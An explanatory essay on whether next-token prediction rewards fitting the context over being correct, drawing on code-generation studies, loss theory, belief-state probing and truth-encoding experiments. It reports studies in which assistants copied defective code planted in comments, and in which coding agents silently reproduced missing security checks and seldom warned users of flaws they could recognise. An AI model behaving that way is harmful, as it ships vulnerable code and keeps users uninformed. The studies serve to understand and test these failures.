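# Does next-token prediction teach language models what fits the context rather than what is correct?

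## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers build language models mainly by next-token prediction, in which they feed the model existing text and, at each token, adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. Some researchers conclude that it teaches a model coherence with context, and teaches correctness only where correctness helps prediction. Context means all the text before the token to predict, including the model's own earlier output. Coherence with context, or fit, means being a likely continuation of that text, whether or not it is true.

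Usually the fitting continuation and the correct one are the same. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example where they differ. A programmer stores several on/off settings in one number, using one binary digit for each, and needs a function that combines two of these numbers. She finds a snippet that adds them with "+", but her program needs "|", the operator that switches on every setting that is on in either number. Both operators give 3 for 1 and 2, but for 1 and 1 "+" gives 2, which represents a different setting.

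Zhang and colleagues gave models the requirement, the snippet and the surrounding program, and asked for an adapted version of the snippet. GPT-4o put 100% of its probability on the incorrect plus sign. When they replaced the plus in the prompt with a blank or an obviously wrong minus sign, GPT-4o wrote the right operator. So a plausible mistake, in a function named "add", was enough to stop the model from writing the operator it otherwise got right. The example is hand-picked, but the problem is common. On a benchmark of 3,683 such mismatches, the best of four models resolved 52.47%.

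### What models do with flawed code

The observation goes back to Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained by next-token prediction on Python code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reasoned that such a model would complete "confused code with confused code", even if it could write better code. To test this, they put examples before a programming task and compared prompts whose examples were correct with prompts whose examples contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. Code with such bugs often runs without raising an error but returns a wrong answer.

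Codex wrote buggier code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained good ones. This gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code narrowed it only slightly. With no examples, Codex also wrote worse code than it did with good ones.

Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts simply confused the model, as any strange input might, because GitHub is full of bugs of this sort. They argued this rather than measuring it, but the trend with model size supports them, since one would expect a larger model to be harder to confuse.

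Some later studies are cited for the same point but show something else. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 lines from Java projects where programmers had made a mistake and later fixed it, and had seven models continue the code from just before each line. GPT-4o produced a verbatim copy of the old bug 152 times and of the fix 151 times. But the prompt stopped before the faulty line, so it gave the model no bug to imitate. The result shows that a wrong line can be the likely one even without such a bug in the prompt, because the model memorised the line or because programmers often make mistakes at that point.

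Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, estimated which version of each line, buggy or fixed, had been in the training data. Their models generated the bug far more often than the fix, even where the data seemed to contain only the fix. The probabilities the models assigned to the two versions were more mixed. Seven measures were used to compare them, of which perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is closest to the training loss. By perplexity, StarCoder2-7B preferred the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix had been in its training data, and in 44% when only the bug had. Two of the measures favoured the fix in both cases, which Al-Kaswan and colleagues took as a sign that the models had learned something about correctness. That is thin evidence, because other measures switched to favouring the bug when only the bug had been in the data.

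Two other studies do put the flaw in the context. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inserted defective code as a comment, which never runs, and asked the assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor to fill in a nearby gap. The assistants wrote more defective code, up to 58.17%. Tagging the comment as vulnerable made little difference, and telling the assistants to ignore it cut the defects by at most 21.84%.

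The best current test is by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They built 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair ask the agent to write the same missing code from the same description. The only difference is whether similar code elsewhere in the project contains a safety check. Sun and colleagues attacked the finished program with an input known to trigger the flaw that the check prevents. All five frontier agents did worse in the insecure projects, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. When the prompt included a general reminder about security, its share was 100% in the secure projects but only 68% in the insecure ones.

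Context mattered much less in a second set of 96 tasks, where the agents wrote a new web application next to finished, unrelated ones that they had no need to consult. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 points, and those whose flaws could not occur in the new application made almost no consistent difference. The agents mostly repeated the kinds of flaw found in the neighbouring applications, which looks more like copying a pattern than inferring the text's latent source, meaning the unobserved kind of author, task or document behind it. A model could lower its loss by inferring that source, but an agent that had inferred a careless author might be expected to write carelessly in general.

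Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents after they had written vulnerable code. When asked to review their work for bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited a similarly flawed piece of existing code in 76.5% of cases. They had hardly ever warned the user unprompted.

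The result shows that today's systems can favor what fits the context over what is correct, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction is the reason. These agents have also had a good deal of post-training (later training on instructions, preferences or checkable rewards), and programmers are supposed to follow a project's conventions.

### The argument and its two versions

Written out, the argument from the training objective has three premises and a conclusion:

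1. The loss, the number that training pushes down, depends only on the distribution of text, that is, on which tokens follow which contexts and how often.
2. Training keeps internal features that lower the loss. A feature is any property of the text that the network computes on its way to a prediction.
3. Likely text and correct text can differ.
4. Therefore training rewards features of fit directly, and features of correctness only indirectly, as far as they help to predict text.

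The claim about the loss is close to a definition, and bugs in code on GitHub show that likely text can differ from correct text. The claim that training keeps whatever lowers the loss is only roughly true, since a real training run can miss useful features and keep useless ones. The conclusion is still hard to deny as worded, but readers can easily take "indirectly" to mean "weakly" or "not at all".

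Some authors go that far, and *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes two examples. Bender and colleagues (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches word sequences together without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) wrote that "the model itself has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", because it fundamentally only predicts sequences.

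The reply to the four-step argument is that it infers how a system works from what the system was trained to do. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare training to natural selection, which selects only for reproduction but still produced animals that track the truth about some things, because doing so helped them reproduce. In the same way, a network that has to predict encyclopedias and worked solutions may do best by keeping track of what is true. The reply does not show that any model does this, which has to be tested by experiment. It also leaves a more modest version of the argument intact, in which a model should track correctness to the extent that doing so helped it predict its training text, and should depart from correctness in contexts where text usually does.

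That modest form is the weak version of the claim, that models represent correctness but context can override it or change what counts as true. The strong version is that they don't represent correctness at all. Chen and colleagues already took the weak view in 2021, since they counted a buggy completion as an alignment failure only if the model was capable of the correct one.

"Correct" also covers two things. Factual correctness means that a statement agrees with the world, regardless of the context. Task correctness means that an answer solves the problem posed, by a standard set outside the text, such as arithmetic or a program's tests. For a fact, such as where Burundi lies relative to Rwanda, a model mostly relies on what it absorbed in training. For a sum or a function, it can often work out the answer from the prompt, so the context can help as well as mislead. In the flags example,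 the surrounding program showed that "|" was needed, while the snippet and its name suggested "+". A finding about one kind of correctness may not apply to the other, and the code studies are all about task correctness.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Behaviour alone cannot decide between the versions, so researchers examine the models' internal computations. GPT-4o wrote the right operator once the plus sign was gone, but a defender of the strong version can say that "|" had then become the likely continuation. The same defence covers the agents that found their own bugs, because a description of a bug usually follows a request to look for bugs.

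Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state, also called the residual stream activation. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state at the last layer, so any information the prediction depends on must reach that hidden state.

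A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's hidden states alone. If the hidden states for true and false statements in a dataset separate along one direction, that direction is a truth direction for the dataset. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks negative cases above positive ones more often than not.

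The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final output step to the hidden state from a middle layer to get a provisional prediction.

Probes and the logit lens only read hidden states. Ablation switches off or replaces the output of a component, such as one attention head, to see what it contributed. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states to change what the model does. Unlike reading, both can show that a component or direction affects the output. Questions about next-token prediction itself are best tested on a base model, which has had next-token pretraining and no post-training.

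### What would count for or against each version

An accurate truth probe is some evidence against the strong version, but not enough. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe trained on labelled sentences may detect "true and commonly believed" or "true and in the style of Wikipedia", which match truth on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. They also tried a method that uses no labels and only requires a sentence and its negation to get opposite scores. On LLaMA 30b, the resulting probes were right 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score, and had mostly learned to detect negation.

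In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, it should not represent both a statement and its negation as true, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. They treat all four as matters of degree. If a truth direction also separated true from false statements on new subjects, and steering along it changed the model's answers accordingly, that would be strong evidence against the strong version of the claim. Failed probes would be much weaker evidence for that version, because a model could store the distinction in a form that a simple classifier misses.

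Supporting the weak version requires a case where the task stays fixed, a change of context makes the answer wrong, and something other than the answer shows that the model had the right one available. Sun and colleagues come close to showing this for task correctness, with the reservation about reviews on request. The weak version would lose support if contexts misled models only on problems they could not solve anyway, or if the effect disappeared as models improved. The effect has not disappeared in the code evidence, where Codex's gap widened with model size and the agents of 2026 still have a large one.

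The weak version can mean either that context overrides correctness or that it changes what counts as true, and these predict different readings from a truth probe. If context only overrides correctness, a good probe should keep marking the right answer while the model writes the wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) conjectured something similar in *Overthinking the Truth* for prompts full of false examples. If context changes what counts as true, the probe's reading should change with the context.

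## What the next-token loss rewards

The argument's first premise, that the loss depends only on the distribution of text, follows from the loss formula. At each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss over the training text.

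Let Q stand for the text's own frequencies: of all the texts that reach a given context, the share that continue with each possible token. Let P stand for the model's predictions. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows Q exactly, and training can't change it. KL(Q ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(Q/P) over the text. It measures how far the predictions are from the frequencies and is never negative. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss reaches its minimum only if P equals Q in every context, so the best possible predictor reproduces the conditional distribution of the text.

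The loss does not measure correctness. Suppose that 70% of the texts that reach some point give the right date for a battle, and 30% give the same wrong date. A model that assigns the two dates probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 at that token. A model that assigns 99% to the right date and 1% to the wrong one has a loss of 1.39, more than twice as much. Correctness can affect the loss only through how often correct continuations appear in the training text, which depends on what people wrote and which texts the developer collected.

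Next-token training favours correct output when the training text is correct. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a theorem about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time into a working memory. If such a network is large enough and minimises the loss, no checking program below a given size can distinguish stretches of its output from real text. Cao and Vempala apply this to training data made of correct calculations. If a small program can check a calculation, the network has to produce almost only correct ones, since the checker could otherwise distinguish its output from the training text. By the same reasoning, if a tenth of the calculations in the training text were wrong, about a tenth of the network's would be wrong too. A network that made far fewer mistakes than its training text could lower its loss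 by making more.

### One visible error

Text comes from many latent sources, and the best prediction averages over them:

P(next | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) × P(next | context, s)

Here s runs over the possible sources, such as kinds of author. Each source's prediction is weighted by how probable that source is given the text so far. Bayes' rule updates the weights as more text comes in.

Suppose 90% of authors are careful and right 99% of the time, while the other 10% are careless and right only 20% of the time. Each author makes a series of statements, and for a given author, whether one statement is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. The chance that a randomly chosen author's first statement is right is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.911.

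Suppose the text now contains one error. A careful author had a 1% chance of making it and a careless author had an 80% chance, so the weights become proportional to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The author is now about 90% likely to be careless, and the chance that the next statement is right falls to 28%. That is the correct forecast even for a model that can identify every right answer, because these authors are right only 28% of the time after an error. If the model put 99% on the right answer, its loss would go up.

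An error favours the careless author by 80 to 1, while a right statement favours the careful one by only about 5 to 1, so it takes several right statements to make up for one error. Before the error, the chance that the next statement is right was 0.911. After the error and one right statement it is 0.483, after two it is 0.780, and after three it is above 0.911 again.

With a forecast of 0.280 for the right answer, what the model writes depends on how the developer uses its predictions. If the developer samples from them, 72% of the statements will be wrong. If the developer always takes the most likely answer, the result depends on whether the careless authors agree with each other. If their errors are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers, each gets about 7%, and the model writes the right answer. If their errors follow a shared rule, the model writes the wrong answer that the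 rule produces.

Riechers and colleagues checked the mixture formula on small transformers trained on artificial text, for which they could calculate the best possible prediction. In one experiment, half of the sequences mentioned only a Mr. Wonka and half only a Mr. Dursley, among filler words. The trained model predicted the name with uncertainty at its first appearance and with confidence afterwards. In another, each sequence recorded the flips of one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. When the coin was fair, the loss rose before it fell, because an early run of heads or tails pointed to a biased coin. With three coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, a single head moves the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip from 50% to 58%. The transformers' losses came close to the calculated curves. So a model can predict its training mixture almost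 perfectly and still predict one source worse after seeing some of its output, because other sources in the mixture look similar.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) derives the same kind of weighting for a predictor trained with squared-error loss on example inputs and answers. In their analysis, a few examples can make the predictor retrieve the wrong skill, but more examples correct the error. If the examples are wrongly labelled, the predictor can still recognise a familiar task from a few of them and do it correctly, but with many it starts to fit the wrong labels. Lin and Lee observed this shift in several models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.

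### Why hidden states carry more than the next token

A model's hidden state holds more than what helps with the very next token, although people often assume otherwise. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the point where a model picks the article. In late layers, the word after the article was among the probe's top five guesses up to about 90% of the time.

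Riechers and colleagues give a general argument that a predictor with limited memory has to separate any two contexts that differ in their probabilities for some continuation, of whatever length. Two such contexts can lead to the same prediction for the next token, but a predictor that treats them as the same will predict worse at some later point. A transformer has more freedom because its attention heads can go back to earlier tokens. But they can read only those tokens' hidden states, so the hidden states together still have to contain the information needed for later predictions.

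Training provides for this directly. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write out the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the network's parameters. For the computation at token i, it is proportional to

∇ℓᵢ + Σ ∇ℓⱼ, summed over all later tokens j > i

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the prediction made at token i. The first term improves the model's immediate prediction. The sum improves what later tokens can read from token i. Monea and colleagues suspected that the two jobs compete for space in one hidden state, so they built a transformer with an extra step for each prediction, which leaves the ordinary tokens to carry mostly memory. It had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes they trained, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the gap grew from 0.042 to 0.068. A variant with the same extra step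 but no separation of the two jobs gained less.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) removed the later signal by blocking every gradient from a later token's loss back to an earlier token. They trained tiny models on children's stories this way, and the loss ended at 3.29, against 2.53 with normal training. Probes for parts of speech worked about as well in both cases, so the models didn't need the later signal to learn simple grammar.

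Rofin and colleagues describe another way a feature can appear where it isn't needed. A transformer uses the same parameters at every token, so a feature that training builds because it helps at one token will show up at others too. Their clearest case is a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Many squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes could still read the contents of those squares from the hidden states, though less accurately than the contents of squares that mattered. The model learned about the irrelevant squares through later moves and the shared parameters, with no measurable contribution from the loss on the next move.

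It is less clear how much of this is preparation for later tokens in ordinary language. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) used the same blocking method earlier and found that the features useful for the next token were mostly the ones useful later as well. Preparation specifically for later tokens increased with model size. Either way, hidden states contain information about much more than one token.

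### Belief states

A predictor that weighs latent sources has to store the weights. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for these weights in small transformers trained on the output of a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. The best way to predict the machine's output is to keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities that the machine emits token x while moving from one hidden state to another, then the new belief after token x is ηT⁽ˣ⁾, rescaled to sum to 1.

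Shai and colleagues calculated the right belief state for every context and found that a linear map could recover it from the transformer's hidden states, even for a machine whose possible belief states form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues' most relevant test used a machine that emits two random digits, each 0 or 1, and then a third digit that is 1 only if the first two differ. This machine has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. A transformer that kept only next-token information should represent those states alike, but distances in this transformer's representation matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, and those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. However, the researchers had to combine all the layers to recover the belief states. Some distinctions that don't affect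 the next token were gone by the last layer.

Later work extends this to sources with several parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the output of five independent machines into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five would need 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would need only 10. The transformer used about 10 and represented each machine in its own subspace. When the machines depended on each other, the transformer still began with separate beliefs, which made it less accurate, and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found separate beliefs, with an R² of at least 0.992, for two machines that respond to each other's output.

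The match with Bayes' rule has limits. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small models and found a direction that shows which hidden cause the evidence favours, but not how many pieces of evidence favour it. A model that worked this way could detect that an author makes mistakes without distinguishing one mistake from three.

All these networks are tiny and were trained on artificial data, and they represent the machine that produced the tokens. For ordinary text, the counterpart of that machine is whatever made the author write those words, including the author's carelessness and, to the extent that authors report them, the facts. Belief states thus explain why the loss would reward information about both, but they don't show how much information about the facts a real model has.

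### How far prediction shapes the hidden states

In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) showed that, under certain conditions, accurate prediction requires tokens that occur in similar contexts to have similar embeddings, the vectors that represent them. This follows because a token's probability depends on how well the model's final hidden state aligns with that token's embedding. In a simulation with 16 groups of words, the distance between two groups' embeddings correlated at 0.79 with the difference between their contexts. A right date and a wrong date occur in much the same contexts, so this result by itself gives no reason to expect their embeddings to be far apart.

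Wang also proved a guarantee for linear probes. A probe's excess error comes partly from having few labelled examples and partly from the representation. The error from the representation is small only if a linear score on the hidden state comes close to the evidence for the label. A truth probe can therefore succeed on a model trained only on prediction, but whether truth meets that condition is a separate question.

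Measurements on full-size models suggest they have plenty of room for information the next token doesn't need. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda started with the direction of the token the model currently predicts and added the directions along which prompts differ most. Together, these directions formed a region that had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands, on prompts that call for a one-word answer. The region stayed about that small in larger models. Disturbing its most variable directions changed the output immediately, and disturbing the next group changed it some tokens later. The many dimensions outside the region had little direct connection to the next token, but the models couldn't generate properly without them.

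A direction can also look unimportant and still affect which token the model predicts. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) identified the 5% of directions in the final hidden state that move the raw token scores least in ten base models. Erasing the information in these directions changed the loss several times as much, on average, as random changes of the same size. They carry much of the difference between the leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". A right answer and a plausible wrong one are often leading candidates too, so a method that drops directions with little effect on the scores might drop the information that separates them, though Xu didn't test this.

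Hidden states in earlier layers are less closely tied to the model's final output. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared intermediate hidden states in six models with the final states they led to and with final states from other contexts. In early layers, many final states from other contexts were closer to the intermediate state than its own final state was, and their number generally shrank with depth. A probe for correctness might therefore work better in the middle of a network than at the end, where the next token matters most.

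### When the given text hides the problem

In the examples so far, what fits the context differs from what is correct because some of the text is wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the two can differ even when all of the text is right. During training, a model predicts each token of an answer given the correct tokens before it. Those earlier tokens can reveal so much that the model never learns to solve the problem.

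Bachmann and Nagarajan's test case is a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The answer is the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to pick the right arm. After that, each node has one outgoing connection, so the model can look up the next node in the list without considering the goal. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

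The model learns the cheat quickly, and after that only the first step provides a useful training signal. To predict that step correctly, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal, and a method that gets one link wrong does no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right method grows exponentially with the length of the path.

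The experiments support this account. Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the path about as often as by picking an arm at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes to the training show that the given text caused the failure. In one, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens, which made the cheat impossible. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new examples. In the other, they reversed the answers so that each path began at the goal, from which there is only one way to go. Even models trained from scratch could then learn the task. More data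 of the original kind wouldn't help, since the cheat fits any amount of it.

This is a failure of learning. With five arms, a model that guesses the first step has a loss of 1.61 there, and a model that solves the problem has a loss of zero. The loss therefore favours the solution, but training doesn't find it, so a model can learn coherence with context even from flawless text. How often this happens with ordinary text is unknown. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it leads to contrived plots when models learn from novels, but they didn't test that.

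### From the loss to the representations

The strong version of the claim, that models don't represent correctness, doesn't follow from any of this, for several reasons.

The loss depends only on a network's predictions, so two networks with the same predictions have the same loss, whatever else their hidden states contain. A network could compute that a statement is false and still predict that the author will make it, without increasing its loss. The irrelevant Othello squares show that networks do carry information of no use for predicting the next token. But the loss doesn't reward keeping such information. Rofin and colleagues found the irrelevant squares less well represented, and Shai and colleagues found some distinctions gone by the last layer. If information about correctness were of no use for prediction, one might expect networks to represent it faintly and unreliably.

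Next-token prediction often rewards correctness, because working out the right answer is the easiest way to predict what a competent author will write. For example, there are far too many possible multiplications to memorise, but the method for doing them is short. When nearly all the authors in the training text multiply correctly, the likely answer is also the right one, and a network that learns to multiply will predict it. How much the network gains from learning the method depends on how much of the text is correct.

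How much the loss rewards correctness also depends on whether the network can compute the right answer. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The writer could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy, but the model is given the product and has to factor it, which becomes infeasible for large enough numbers. The best it can do then is produce something that looks like a list of primes. The loss rewards correctness most where the right answer is common in the text and the network can compute it.

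When a model gets worse after reading mistakes, that can be a sign that it recognised them. In the example with two kinds of author, the chance of a right statement fell to 0.280 after an error and would have risen to 0.973 after a right statement. Only a model that can tell right statements from errors can make this adjustment. Any other model has to give the same forecast in both cases, and the best such forecast is 0.911. Chen and colleagues took Codex's decline after examples with subtle bugs as evidence that it imitates its context, and the same decline could also be evidence that it noticed the bugs.

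However, a model could show the same decline without recognizing errors. Careless authors may also misspell words or format their code badly, and a model could use those signs even if it couldn't identify any correct answers. It could also repeat a pattern from the prompt, as the coding agents seem to have done, because it can copy code that lacks a safety check without detecting that the check is missing. The decline would count as recognition only if it followed errors that don't affect the style and appeared on problems where the model has no earlier mistake to copy.

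## When tracking truth lowers the loss

In the example with careful and careless authors, a model predicts better if it can tell right statements from errors. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, use this idea to explain why truth directions exist. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the hoax claim as false can raise the probability of "flat" and so lower its loss. It can do this without truth labels if falsehoods cluster in its training corpus and it has stored enough facts to recognise one.

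### Do falsehoods cluster?

The evidence for clustering comes from the dataset in *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), for which annotators judged whether each event in a set of articles took place. Ravfogel and colleagues kept the 71,274 event mentions in the training portion that had a definite label, and 2.09% were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent.

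Certain-false events cluster only weakly within articles. When one event in an article is certain-false, the probability that another is also certain-false rises from the chance rate of about 2% to about 4%. The other event is still certain-true about 96% of the time.

The labels also record whether events happened according to the text, not whether the text's claims are true. Li and colleagues told annotators to judge from the text alone and ignore outside knowledge, so "certain-false" marks an event that the text says did not happen. In "the army did not attack", the attack gets this label, even though the sentence may be true. So the count shows that events which didn't happen cluster in articles. The articles come from Wikipedia, as the paper on the underlying dataset, *MAVEN* (2020), explains, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news. One wouldn't expect many false claims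 in Wikipedia articles.

The hypothesis is plausible for other reasons. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Covid vaccines, which both the US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars write about. The two are unlikely to make errors equally often. But the event labels can't show how strongly false claims cluster in the text that models learn from.

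### A world of four tokens

Real text mixes truth with style, topic and word frequency. To separate them, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial world in which each training example has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are attributes. An example might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in the example are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random from the full list of attributes.

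These examples have no style, and the random errors follow no pattern a network could copy. The only sign that the second attribute will be wrong is that the first one is wrong, and a network can detect the first error only if it has stored the correct attribute for x.

How much does detecting it help? Let A be the number of attributes, and suppose that A is large and that the network has stored every fact. Let T be a single bit that records whether the example is true. A network that ignores T should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the list. Its loss on the last token is then

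- −ln ρ in true examples, which make up a share ρ of the total;
- ln A − ln(1 − ρ) in false examples, which make up a share 1 − ρ.

The average is −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln A.

A network that uses T has a loss of zero in true examples. In false examples it can only guess among all the attributes, at a loss of ln A. Its average is (1 − ρ) ln A, so the bit saves

H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

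This saving is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures the uncertainty about T. It peaks at 0.693 when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.99 it is 0.056, about a twelfth as much. Most of that 0.056 comes from the 1% of examples that are false, where a network without the bit would still put 99% of its probability on the correct attribute.

The reduction in loss also depends on perfect clustering, since the two statements in an example are always both true or both random. If statements in the toy world clustered only as weakly as the labelled events in the Wikipedia articles, knowing whether the first one was true would lower the loss by about 0.0002. A long document contains more than one earlier statement to go by, but the incentive to track truth in real text could still be much smaller than in the toy world.

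### How one layer detects a falsehood

To find out how a network could compute the bit, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer whose attention head averages over the tokens so far. They gave each token its own coordinates in the hidden state, which makes the learned matrix easy to read. Some coordinates represent subjects in the input. Others are outputs, where a high value makes the corresponding token more likely to come next.

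After training, each subject token subtracts its own input coordinate and adds to the output for its stored attribute. "Capital of France" thus contributes minus France and plus Paris. Each attribute token does the opposite, so "Paris" contributes plus France and minus Paris. When the text pairs France with Paris, these contributions cancel. When it pairs France with Rome, "Rome" contributes plus Italy and minus Rome, and nothing cancels. In symbols, the pair contributes

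−α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y)

where e marks input coordinates, u marks outputs, g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. If y is the correct attribute, the squared length of this sum is smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ than if it is wrong. A true pair therefore leaves a shorter vector.

Next, normalisation, a standard part of transformers, rescales the hidden state to a fixed length. Once the network has read "Churchill's nationality", the hidden state also contains a push towards "British". After a true pair, the vector is short and this push makes up a larger part of it, so rescaling amplifies the push and the network predicts "British" with confidence. After a false pair, the vector is longer, so the push towards "British" ends up smaller. It is then only as strong as the leftover push towards "Paris", and the network gives the two answers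 equal probability.

Normalisation also lets a linear probe detect the difference. Before normalisation, the hidden state includes a component that marks the token's position and has the same size in every example. Dividing the hidden state by its length makes this component smaller when the original vector was longer. In a simplified case where all four coefficients are 1, the component's size at the attribute token is 0.71 for a true pair and 0.58 for a false one, so a threshold between those values separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones at the attribute token in their one-layer model.

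The truth signal here is a comparison between the text and the network's memory. In this simplified network, it appears even when every training example is true and the signal does not help prediction, because it is a by-product of how the network stores facts. Under the same conditions, it does not appear if the network can also learn where to direct its attention. The analysis suggests that this is because training on only true examples pushes the attention head towards the current token, and the network stops using the earlier pair.

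### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer network, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true examples. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 in both true and false examples. A linear truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples, of which about 10,000 were false. At about the same time, the probability of the correct attribute in false examples fell.

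The reductions in loss help to explain why the network learns the facts before it encodes truth. A network that has learned none of the facts has a loss of ln 512 = 6.24 on the last token. Storing the facts lowers this to about 0.12, and using the truth bit lowers it to about 0.06. The network also can't compute the bit until it has stored the facts. With a higher share of true examples, the bit reduces the loss less, and the encoding appeared even later. The encoding still appeared with 99.9% true examples, but not with 100%.

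After 5,000 batches, the network had learned nearly every fact but had no linear truth direction, so a probe applied then would have failed. A probe can therefore fail because training stopped too early, even when next-token prediction can produce such a direction.

### Tests on real sentences

The first test with natural language used CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual sentences, such as statements of which language a person speaks. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by replacing the answer with another of the same kind. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, again making 99% of the pairs true. They then trained small transformers of two, five and nine layers on the pairs. The networks memorised the facts first and developed a truth encoding later. By the end of training, a linear probe on the last layer separated true from false sentences almost perfectly,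 and the probability that the networks gave to the right answer had fallen in false pairs.

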